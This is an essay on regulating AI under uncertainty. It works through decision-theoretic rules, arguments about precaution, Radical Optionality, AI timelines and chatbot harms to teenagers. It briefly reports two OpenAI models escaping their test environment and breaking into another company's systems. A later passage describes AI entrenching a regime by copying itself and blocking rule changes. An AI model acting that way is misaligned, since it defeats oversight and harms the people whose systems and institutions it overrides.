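People can reason about a choice without probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard method. The decision maker lists the possible actions and the possible states of the world, then judges how well each action would do in each state. If one action does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, the decision maker can discard the worse one. Nearly everyone accepts that step. There are several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions, but no best one.

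### Three ways to choose

The scores in this table are invented and run from 0 to 100. The strict rule is a ban on training models stronger than today's. The light rule makes developers report dangerous incidents and admit inspectors. Each of the next three columns describes where AI would take the world if there were no rules. (If the columns were final outcomes instead, the table would assume that rules can't change the ending, which is premise 2.)

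| | Heading for catastrophe | Heading for a middle future | Heading for utopia | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict rule | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Light rule | 20 | 60 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| No rule | 0 | 55 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

One approach, called maximin, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the strict rule. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recommends this approach for AI. It argues that a rule is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even before anyone can measure the rule's costs and benefits.

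The statistician Leonard Savage thought maximin too pessimistic and in 1951 proposed choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret instead. Regret is the gap between an action's score and the best score available in the same state. If AI was heading for utopia, the strict rule gets 50 and no rule gets 100, so the strict rule's regret is 50. The light rule has the smallest maximum regret, at 20. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that this method agrees with maximin only in special cases, though people sometimes confuse the two. Climate researchers have tried minimising regret on a similar problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 model structures from the published literature, without assuming which is right, and finds that this approach favours faster emissions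 cuts.

Keeping options open means judging a rule partly by what the government could still do after learning more. Suppose the government discovers in time which column describes the real world. If it began with the light rule, it already has inspectors and information, so it can tighten or drop the rule, losing perhaps 5 points by switching late. It then scores 35, 60 and 95, at most 5 points below the best available score in each column. A government that began with no rule might see the danger but have nobody able to enforce a ban.

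If the discovery comes too late to tighten the light rule, that rule scores 20 in the catastrophe column again. It may then be better to start with the strict rule and relax it later, because a delayed utopia can still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. If this approach scores 40, 50 and 85, its largest regret is 15, slightly better than the light rule's 20. But the government has to be willing to lift the ban, and governments can keep bans after the reasons for them are gone.

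The answers also depend on which states go into the table, as Dominitz and Manski warn, and on how large the scores are. Without the catastrophe column, maximin favours the light rule and minimising regret favours having no rule. If every score in the utopia column were ten times higher, the largest regret would be 500 for the strict rule, 100 for the light rule and still 40 for having no rule. Someone who expects an enormous utopia can therefore oppose regulation without claiming that rules are ineffective. This is probably the best case against rules when the odds are unknown, but changing the catastrophe scores to 40, −500 and −1,000 would make the strict rule best again.

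The pointlessness argument doesn't need probabilities either. Under it, the three scores in each column are almost the same, with no rule slightly ahead. But filling in the table that way requires being sure what every rule would do in every state, which is hard when nobody can estimate the technology's risks.

Sometimes the odds make little difference to the choice. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) simulates a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also slows research on stronger models. Gan also uses minimax regret to study a regulator who must commit to fixed shares of computing power before knowing how well safety research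 works. Committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In the modern version, a mugger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward later. As *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains, the promised reward can grow faster than its probability shrinks, so the mugger can always name a reward large enough to persuade someone who decides by multiplying reward by probability.

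In *Rules for Robots* (2023), James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the same trick in the case for AI rules. He complains that any cost seems worth bearing if it reduces even the most remote chance of human extinction. He wants regulators to demand evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would solve it. If they have that evidence, he accepts that there may be good reasons to spend a great deal.

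His complaint partly applies to the earlier calculation that lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The multiplication is correct, but anyone can propose a probability that small without any way to check it. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison for AI risk as a whole, but it accepts that more speculative plans will probably fall further short of their supporters' best estimates. That is a reason to discount weakly supported estimates. Still, the mugger relies on probabilities that nobody would normally act on, and 5% is not that small, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

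Maximin is easier to exploit than multiplying probabilities by payoffs, because the mugger only needs to get a horrible possibility into the table, without offering a probability for it. Its supporters therefore limit when to use it. The Lawfare article requires a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Sunstein's book *Averting Catastrophe* reserves maximin for cases where officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. Calling a risk nontrivial is a rough judgement of its probability, so these approaches still depend partly on probability. That isn't a serious problem, since it is much easier to tell 5% from one in a trillion than to tell 5% from 15%.

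The demand for evidence is hard to apply to extinction, because conclusive evidence would come too late. Broughel assumes there would be early signs. Some have appeared since he wrote, such as the two OpenAI models that left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. His test is reasonable if incidents like this count as evidence.

### Precaution against regulation

Broughel also argues that precaution can justify avoiding rules. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years and led to many deaths in poor countries. A pause on AI could likewise stop careful companies while North Korea or a group of hackers carried on.

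The table can include a fourth state, in which a careless rival takes the lead if careful developers stop. Suppose the strict rule scores 10 there, the light rule 30 and no rule 25. The strict rule's worst score is now 10, so maximin favours the light rule, whose worst score is 20.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that decision theory under uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle. This is too simple, because decision theory doesn't require maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Even maximin leads to a strict rule only if stopping AI development is safer than continuing it. Bengio's advice to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, is easier to defend. He said that "nobody has a crystal ball", so governments should invest in seeing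 further ahead and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases.

Broughel thinks the default should be resilience, relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. He lists eight scenarios and finds resilience the better choice in four, while either resilience or prevention might be better in the other four. But this count doesn't account for how likely or serious each scenario is. In one of his undecided cases, AI threatens human existence and a policy could avert the danger cheaply, and it is hard to see why prevention wouldn't be better there. He does accept strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

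*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, a more careful kind of precaution, to AI. Under this principle, governments should act against a possible catastrophe without waiting for conclusive evidence, but choose the cheapest methods that work.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to go ahead

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that we should accept our ignorance and "take the plunge". Nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the changes they would bring, good or bad, and he thinks AI is just as unpredictable. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments about disaster. He thinks it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a transformed society would hold together, so people who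 keep arguing become more and more pessimistic.

Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that most living Americans have known is ending anyway. A society that holds back on AI would still face upheaval, quite possibly without getting anything in return. It might also let China take the lead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He does support AI safety research and has funded some of it.

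The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. "MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. He argues that not knowing what the aliens wanted would be no reason to assume we were safe.

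Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's argument and finds a problem with each. The first is that AI is probably safe because no major invention has killed humanity so far, but one could equally compare AI with the roughly dozen times in human evolution that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor. The second is that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred scenarios, but anyone can lower that figure by inventing more scenarios, however far-fetched. The third is that a danger nobody has proved should be treated as having zero probability. Doctors made this mistake early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people.

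These replies are convincing. If there are a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each, and 30 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 30%, even though each scenario is unlikely. Alexander's own starting point has a similar weakness. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Extinction would then start at 50% if the options are extinction and survival, but at a third if they are catastrophe, a middle future and utopia. His estimate of 33% doesn't depend on this rule, because he reached it by thinking about AI in particular.

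He doesn't really answer Cowen's best argument, which is that holding back from AI is impossible. If Cowen is right, every score for the strict rule should be lower. But his argument depends on predicting that holding back would bring chaos with little reward and that cooperation would fail, and a radical agnostic shouldn't trust forecasts like these. The argument is also about halting AI, and a duty to report dangerous incidents wouldn't stop a society from developing it.

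### Too early or too late

Waiting for better information can make a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI worsens this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, because AI develops quickly, spreads across many sectors and is hard to inspect.

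*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example of acting too early. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The EU's decision to revise its AI Act before it was fully in force is a recent example of opposition from established interests. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies. The EU had regulated early and still met powerful opponents, so there may be no period when ignorance is the only obstacle to regulating AI.

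*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) concludes that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* favors rules for specific uses and ways to redress harm when it occurs. This approach could work well for a biased hiring program, because a court can compensate the applicants, but after an extinction nobody would be left to award or receive compensation.

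### Radical Optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate before they decide how much regulation to impose. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. AI could, within ten years, bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
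4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments have to start before the technology arrives.

They agree with libertarians that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They also reject the strictest form of precaution, partly because powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

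Most of their proposals are about information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to a government office, and independent auditors would check that the developers followed their own policies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule that the American government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The law would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even if their employer has done nothing illegal.

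Governments would test models, pay for outside testing, share findings with allies and set security standards to prevent theft. They would hire more experts than they need now, and perhaps keep people from industry in reserve for emergencies. Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had decided on a federal approach to the same problem.

Winter and Bullock want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a rule covers, because agencies can update a definition faster. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best reasoning models of the time, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

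The plan is radical mainly in its budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "almost unlimited" money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. This is close to the reasoning Broughel objects to, because the benefit could be minute. A 5% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 0.4 lives in expectation, which is worth about $4 million at the usual American value of a life. The reporting rules and whistleblower protections, however, are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

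One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose collect information instead of forbidding anything. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents. That worry is sensible, but without those powers their plan would make governments better at recognising a dangerous model than at stopping one.

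### Pilots, sunset clauses and triggers

Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, also distrusts forecasts, but he wants governments to learn by trying out rules. They would run pilot programmes and evaluate them rigorously. Laws would have mandatory reviews and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Agencies would measure the results of their rules, and politicians would admit when something hadn't worked. He has in mind questions such as how schools should teach writing and how states should retrain workers. He adds that even popular rules should not interfere unjustifiably with basic freedoms such as speech and religion.

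A sunset clause helps with the Collingridge dilemma, because a bad early rule expires unless someone defends it. Good rules can expire too, since opponents only have to block the renewal. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University, recommends regular review as the default for new technologies, but for extreme risks it suggests working through possible scenarios before any occur.

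In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes passing laws now that take effect only if specified conditions are met. If many people lose their jobs, for example, unemployment benefits would rise automatically. Safety duties would become stricter as models became more powerful, and after a certain point the law might ban AI from using laboratory robots to make new biological agents. Legislators wouldn't have to guess which future was coming, and companies would know in advance what to expect.

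### If advanced AI arrives within two years

A short deadline would hurt Frazier's programme most. He expects "a decade (if not decades)" of adjustment, a timeline that would also suit people who see AI as a normal technology. A pilot that takes six months to set up, a year to run and six months to evaluate would use up the two years before it could lead to any law. Shorter trials might still help schools, and legislators could renew a law every year instead of every five, but learning from mistakes only works if people survive them.

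Much of what *Radical Optionality* proposes could be ready in time. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection could start within months of becoming law, because they affect only a few companies, and California and the EU already require some of the same documents. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting a large reserve of experts and setting up secure channels for sensitive information takes years, so a government starting now might finish only part of that work. They accept that if dangerous AI were imminent, preparation could stop being enough and substantive regulation might be necessary, which is the case in the table where a light rule is in place and there is no time left to tighten it.

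In theory, Skladany's triggers suit a short deadline best, since the stricter duties would begin without another vote. But the legislature has to pass the law first, and the DeepSeek case shows how quickly a numerical threshold can go out of date. A trigger based on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, would stay current longer. Testing for that ability would require the kind of expert evaluators that Winter and Bullock want governments to hire.

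A short deadline also strengthens the case for starting with a strict rule and relaxing it later, but an international ban would be much harder to arrange in two years than a reporting requirement. Governments can sometimes act quickly without a new law, as the American government did when it took Anthropic's best models off the market. Officials would still have to work out which models to stop, and could do so better if companies already had to report what their models can do.

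## Why harms before the final outcome might count

If advanced AI arrives within two years and leads to catastrophe or utopia soon afterwards, a law against a lesser harm will protect people for only a few years. Premise 3 of the pointlessness argument is that such protection is too brief or too small to matter. The case for rules on chatbots, layoffs or struggling towns depends on that premise being false, because hardly anyone thinks such rules would determine which outcome occurs.

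### The best case for ignoring the interim

A woman of 30 might lose her career to AI and have ten bad years. If utopia follows, she could live for another 1,400 years, going by Bostrom's figures. The bad decade would then be about the same share of her life as seven months of an 80-year life today, and she would end up far richer and healthier than any employment law could have made her. If AI kills everyone instead, her career would have ended anyway. Either way, saving her job would have made little difference to her life as a whole.

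Some of the people building AI talk in similar terms. Musk advises people not to worry about putting money aside for the next 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to give everyone whatever they want and, within five years, better medical care than anyone can get now. Altman is more careful. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he admits that whole classes of jobs will go, but expects the world to get richer so quickly that it can seriously consider policies it never could before. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that the next few years will be "a painful adjustment".

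Musk and Altman are talking about savings and jobs, not regulation. But a defender of premise 3 can apply their reasoning to regulation and claim that the harms before the final outcome are tiny compared with what follows, and that utopia could make up for them.

### Small compared with what

Musk's advice is risky to follow. Suppose a 45-year-old saves $5,000 a year for 20 years. If abundance arrives, the saver has given up $100,000 of spending unnecessarily but won't miss it. If it doesn't, someone who saved nothing is poor at 65. Saving therefore makes sense unless abundance is almost certain, even though $100,000 is tiny compared with what Musk promises. Many Americans couldn't cope with even a short delay in abundance arriving. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had an emergency fund covering three months of expenses, and fewer than half could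 cover a $2,000 expense from their savings.

A cheap rule is a similar kind of insurance, and if premise 2 is true, its benefits only have to exceed its own cost.

If harms didn't count because they are small compared with utopia, ordinary medical care wouldn't count either. Setting a broken leg does just as little good compared with a thousand years of abundance, yet nobody thinks fracture clinics should close. A defender of the comparison could answer that the clinics already exist, whereas a new law takes political effort that would be better used to prevent catastrophe. That effort should be counted, but someone who accepts premise 2 can't give this answer, because they think effort to prevent catastrophe is wasted.

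### Whether utopia could compensate people

A better argument is that a good final outcome would compensate people for earlier harm, because this doesn't dismiss the harm. But the argument fails if the outcome is catastrophic. A ten-year-old who has five years left will spend a third of her life in the interim period, and nothing afterwards will make up for the harm she suffers during it.

A good final outcome can't help people who die before it arrives. Kinder describes a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his early sixties who now drives for Uber and is skipping a medical procedure he probably needs. If the delay kills him, he won't benefit from any later prosperity.

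People who are harmed before utopia but survive to see it are compensated only if someone pays them. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers, whether or not they did. Suppose automation gains a company's owner $10 million and costs a worker $1 million. By this test it is an improvement, because the owner could pay the worker $1 million and still be $9 million ahead. But if the owner keeps the money, the worker has lost $1 million.

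Kinder doubts that the winners will pay. She points out that Google co-founder Sergey Brin responded to a proposed tax on billionaires in California by moving to Nevada and spending tens of millions of dollars to fight it. She doesn't defend the tax. A recent federal law cut health coverage and food aid for poor people when the country was richer than ever. Kinder also expects some countries to attract billionaires with low taxes instead of cooperating to tax them.

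This is decent evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about a world of great abundance, where sharing would be much cheaper. A 1% tax on a fortune that had grown a hundredfold would raise as much as taking the entire original fortune. Still, somebody would have to levy the tax, and people who had lost their jobs and bargaining power would depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners.

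A moral objection also applies, even if everyone is compensated. A stranger's coming inheritance doesn't justify breaking their leg, because the inheritance doesn't come from you and breaking the leg does nothing to bring it about. Similarly, a company that carelessly sells a dangerous chatbot can't excuse the injuries by pointing to cures that other people may discover later, because it could have made the chatbot safer without delaying those cures.

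The objection is weaker when the harm is part of how the benefit comes about. If AI makes legal advice cheap, some lawyers will lose income, and it is hard to prevent that without keeping legal advice expensive. Those lawyers may be owed help, but not permanent protection from competition. People who care only about total well-being will not be persuaded by claims about what anyone is owed. For them, the argument rests on how much harm a rule prevents, which depends partly on how long the interim lasts.

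### How far forecasts of the interim differ

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The main reason, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that using AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

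Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, recently discussed the question with Ege Erdil, who earlier co-wrote *The future of AI is already written* and is now at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) traces most of their disagreement to whether recursive self-improvement could produce about ten years of progress in six months without extra chips. Kokotajlo thinks this will more likely than not happen within about three years. Erdil gives it 10 to 20% because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher probability.

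| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
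| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Bill Gates | An era of abundance | In about 20 years |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Kokotajlo and Erdil spoke, explains his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Gates's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Gates Says AI Transition to Abundance Could Take About 20 Years*. He called it "a reasonably safe number" and expected the years before abundance to be turbulent, with winners and losers. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) reports that two months before giving that figure, he saw a very high chance of "a net negative outcome" on the current course.

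The rows of the table describe different events, so the dates can't be compared directly. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that often go together: AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very shortly after that. Each prediction is about both direction and speed, so someone can accept where AI is heading and still doubt how fast it will get there. An extreme outcome could come well after a laboratory builds its first superhuman AI researcher.

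Several writers expect that last stretch to be slow. The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* says adaptation, in which people restructure their work around a technology, takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering. Cowen says nobody knows how long the rebuilding will take, but thinks people who expect it within a year or two are very wrong. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when, if ever, AI could go on growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

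The short forecasts are worth taking seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Erdil's forecast has also shortened. In an earlier interview with Patel, he put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away.

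But the forecasts can move by a year in less time than a legislature needs to pass a bill. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts before 2028 also leaves a 35–65% chance that this happens later or never. Even on the boldest of these forecasts, it would be reckless to plan as if no ordinary years were left.

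### Kinder's messy middle

In a 2026 essay, Kinder describes three "realities". Reality 1 is the present, in which AI is everywhere but the overall employment figures are mostly fine. In Reality 3, AI and robots can do essentially everything people do, and the economy produces an enormous surplus. The main questions then are how to share the surplus, how to preserve democracy and what people should do with their time.

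Kinder thinks the period before Reality 3, which she calls Reality 2 or the "messy middle", could last for decades. The people in Silicon Valley who dismiss her proposals expect the world to skip it. During this period, she expects job losses to be concentrated among well-paid office workers, while most physical work continues.

Kinder uses the example of an airport to argue that Reality 2 will last a long time. An airport employs pilots, baggage handlers, cooks, security screeners, wheelchair attendants, gate agents who deal with furious passengers after a cancellation, and people who unblock toilets at two in the morning. She thinks some of these jobs will disappear in five or ten years, but probably not most, and she thinks the same is true of hospitals, building sites, nursing homes and restaurants. She admits that she could be wrong, but thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect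 machines to do all of this work within a decade.

The airport example is persuasive about the present, but robots are improving. Even Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. More importantly, the example shows only why abundance could take a long time. Someone could use AI to design a biological weapon before robots can carry luggage, so the interim before a catastrophe could be much shorter than the interim before abundance.

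### How the interim could shape the ending

Kinder argues that "the transition partly is the destination", meaning that the political and social arrangements people build during the upheaval will determine what kind of society they have afterwards. She compares Britain and Germany after the Second World War. By 1970 they had roughly similar output per person, but the different routes they had taken shaped their politics, welfare states and social trust for generations. She thinks an America that managed the arrival of AI well and one that managed it badly could likewise have identical economic statistics but be very different places to live.

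The comparison is suggestive but loose. West Germany had also lost a war, lived under occupation and been cut off from the east, so it is hard to say how much of the later difference came from how each country managed its economy. Kinder also fears a backlash like the one that followed factory closures, in which voters elect populists who stop AI development entirely, but someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might welcome that halt.

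Lock-in is a more definite link between the interim and the final outcome. It occurs when a set of values, institutions or holders of power becomes effectively permanent. Past regimes fell partly because rulers died, officials changed their minds and soldiers refused orders. MacAskill and Assadi explain how AI could remove these weaknesses in the summary of their paper published by Forethought. An AI system enforcing a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and check its goals against the original version. It could also block any attempt to change the rules.

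They suggest that settling space could have a similar effect. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches one first might keep it indefinitely, and the first division of territory would last.

A short period of power can have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for only ten years and uses that time to develop ways to keep it for another twenty. If advanced AI arrives within those twenty years, the dictator can use it to make the regime permanent. Stopping the ten-year dictatorship would have prevented the permanent one. MacAskill and Assadi also list other early choices that could last, such as the values that developers give to powerful AI systems, the design of the first global institutions, and whether powerful countries remain democratic while AI is improving rapidly.

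They want people concerned with the long-term future to work on anything that could change its expected value by at least 0.1%. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would halve that value. A law that kept officials from using AI to rig elections would meet the standard if it lowered the chance of such a dictatorship by 0.2 percentage points, since half of 0.2% is 0.1%.

Democracies also need to be able to make difficult decisions about AI later. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty, America should stop antagonising China now. Early harms at home could matter for the same reason, since voters who feel abandoned may be less willing to trust their government with these decisions.

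A defender of the pointlessness argument can fairly object that this reasoning challenges premise 2 as much as premise 3, because it assumes that rules can affect the long-term future. The reasoning also supports some rules much more than others. A law on AI in elections or on concentrated power could plausibly influence who is in charge when advanced AI arrives. A duty to protect teenagers from chatbots probably wouldn't, and claiming otherwise relies on a long chain of guesses, so that duty has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

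### Counting injuries in every branch

An invented example shows how much that harm can count. Suppose a rule prevents 100 serious injuries a year. There is an 80% chance that an extreme outcome arrives at the end of year five, with catastrophe and utopia equally likely, and a 20% chance that ordinary life continues, in which case the rule stays in force for 30 years.

| What happens | Probability | Injuries prevented | Contribution to the expected total |
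| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe after five years | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| Utopia after five years | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| Ordinary life continues | 20% | 3,000 | 600 |

The rule prevents 1,000 injuries in expectation. More than half of that total comes from the least likely group of futures, those without an extreme outcome, because the rule works for much longer there. Even if an extreme outcome were certain to come in year five, the rule would still prevent 500 injuries.

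This simple count omits a point in favor of premise 3. The victims' suffering would end if everyone died, and also if utopia arrived and could heal them. If the injuries are spread evenly over the five years, each victim would suffer for two and a half years on average before either outcome, so the rule prevents 1,250 years of suffering. If ordinary life continues instead and each victim would have lived with the injury for 40 years, the rule prevents 120,000 years of suffering. The expected total is 25,000 years, of which ordinary life accounts for 24,000. So the assumptions most favorable to premise 3 greatly reduce what the rule achieves before an extreme outcome, but they don't change the 20% chance that no extreme outcome occurs.

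The rule's cost then matters. Suppose that preventing a lifelong injury is worth $1 million, and that preventing an injury that an extreme outcome would cut short is worth $250,000. An expensive version of the rule costs $200 million to set up and $40 million a year to run, while a cheap version costs nothing to set up and $10 million a year to run.

| | Extreme outcome after five years | Ordinary life for 30 years | Expected value if the extreme outcome is 80% likely | Expected value if it is 90% likely |
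| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive rule | −$275 million | $1,600 million | $100 million | −$88 million |
| Cheap rule | $75 million | $2,700 million | $600 million | $338 million |

Someone who is 90% sure of an extreme outcome in five years therefore has a good reason to reject the expensive rule. Part of premise 3 is sound, since a short interim does count against rules that take years to pay for themselves. But the cheap rule is worth making in every column, whenever the outcome comes, because its yearly benefit exceeds its yearly cost from the start.

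### Four questions about an intermediate harm

An intermediate harm can thus justify a rule by itself, but not every harm does. Four questions help to tell which ones do.

1. **Is the harm real?** There should be evidence that people are suffering it or soon will, and not just alarming headlines.
2. **Does AI cause it?** Besides the engineer, Kinder tells the story of a senior aid official who faces a 60% pay cut after losing her job. The American government had closed her agency, so no rule about AI would have saved her post.
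3. **Would a rule reduce it at acceptable cost?** Useful products that people lose count as a cost here too.
4. **Does the case hold whichever ending follows?** The Carnegie Endowment recommends preparing for a wide range of outcomes, partly by piloting wage insurance, which makes up some of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If AI displaces few people, the scheme pays out little, and if it displaces many, they get help at once, whatever happens ten years later. A six-year course for a profession that AI might automate in three years would be a much worse bet.

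## Harms to children

Rules that protect children are the least disputed kind of AI regulation. In August 2026, California's senate gave final approval to a law on children and chatbots by 39 votes to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI supported the law even though the company will have to obey it.

Opponents of regulation often argue that adults should be free to choose their own risks. This argument is much weaker for a 13-year-old, who can't consent like an adult to using a product that encourages long and intimate conversations. Teenagers' judgement is still developing, and experts told Fortune (2026) that teenagers may struggle to understand what chatbots can't do. Harm in childhood can also last a lifetime. For example, a 14-year-old who develops an eating disorder may live with it for sixty years.

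These reasons make a harm to a child more serious, but they don't show that the harm is common, that AI causes it or that a law would reduce it.

### How teenagers use chatbots

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, with about three in ten using them every day. Much of this use is for homework and looking things up. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person, though most users still spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

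It is much less clear how chatbot use affects children. The best-known experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), covered only adults. It randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so this correlation doesn't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people talk to chatbots more.

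OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The figure covers all ages and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, but it shows how often the quality of a chatbot's answer might matter.

### What chatbots tell a teenager in trouble

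For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with urgent problems, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault, and talked to 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly gave ChatGPT 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The group chose prompts likely to expose failures, so this figure doesn't show how often teenagers' ordinary conversations go wrong.

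Both tests are from 2025, and newer models may do better. The tests measured what chatbots wrote, not what happened to any child. Still, the gap between 22% and 83% suggests that companies could make companion chatbots considerably safer with existing methods.

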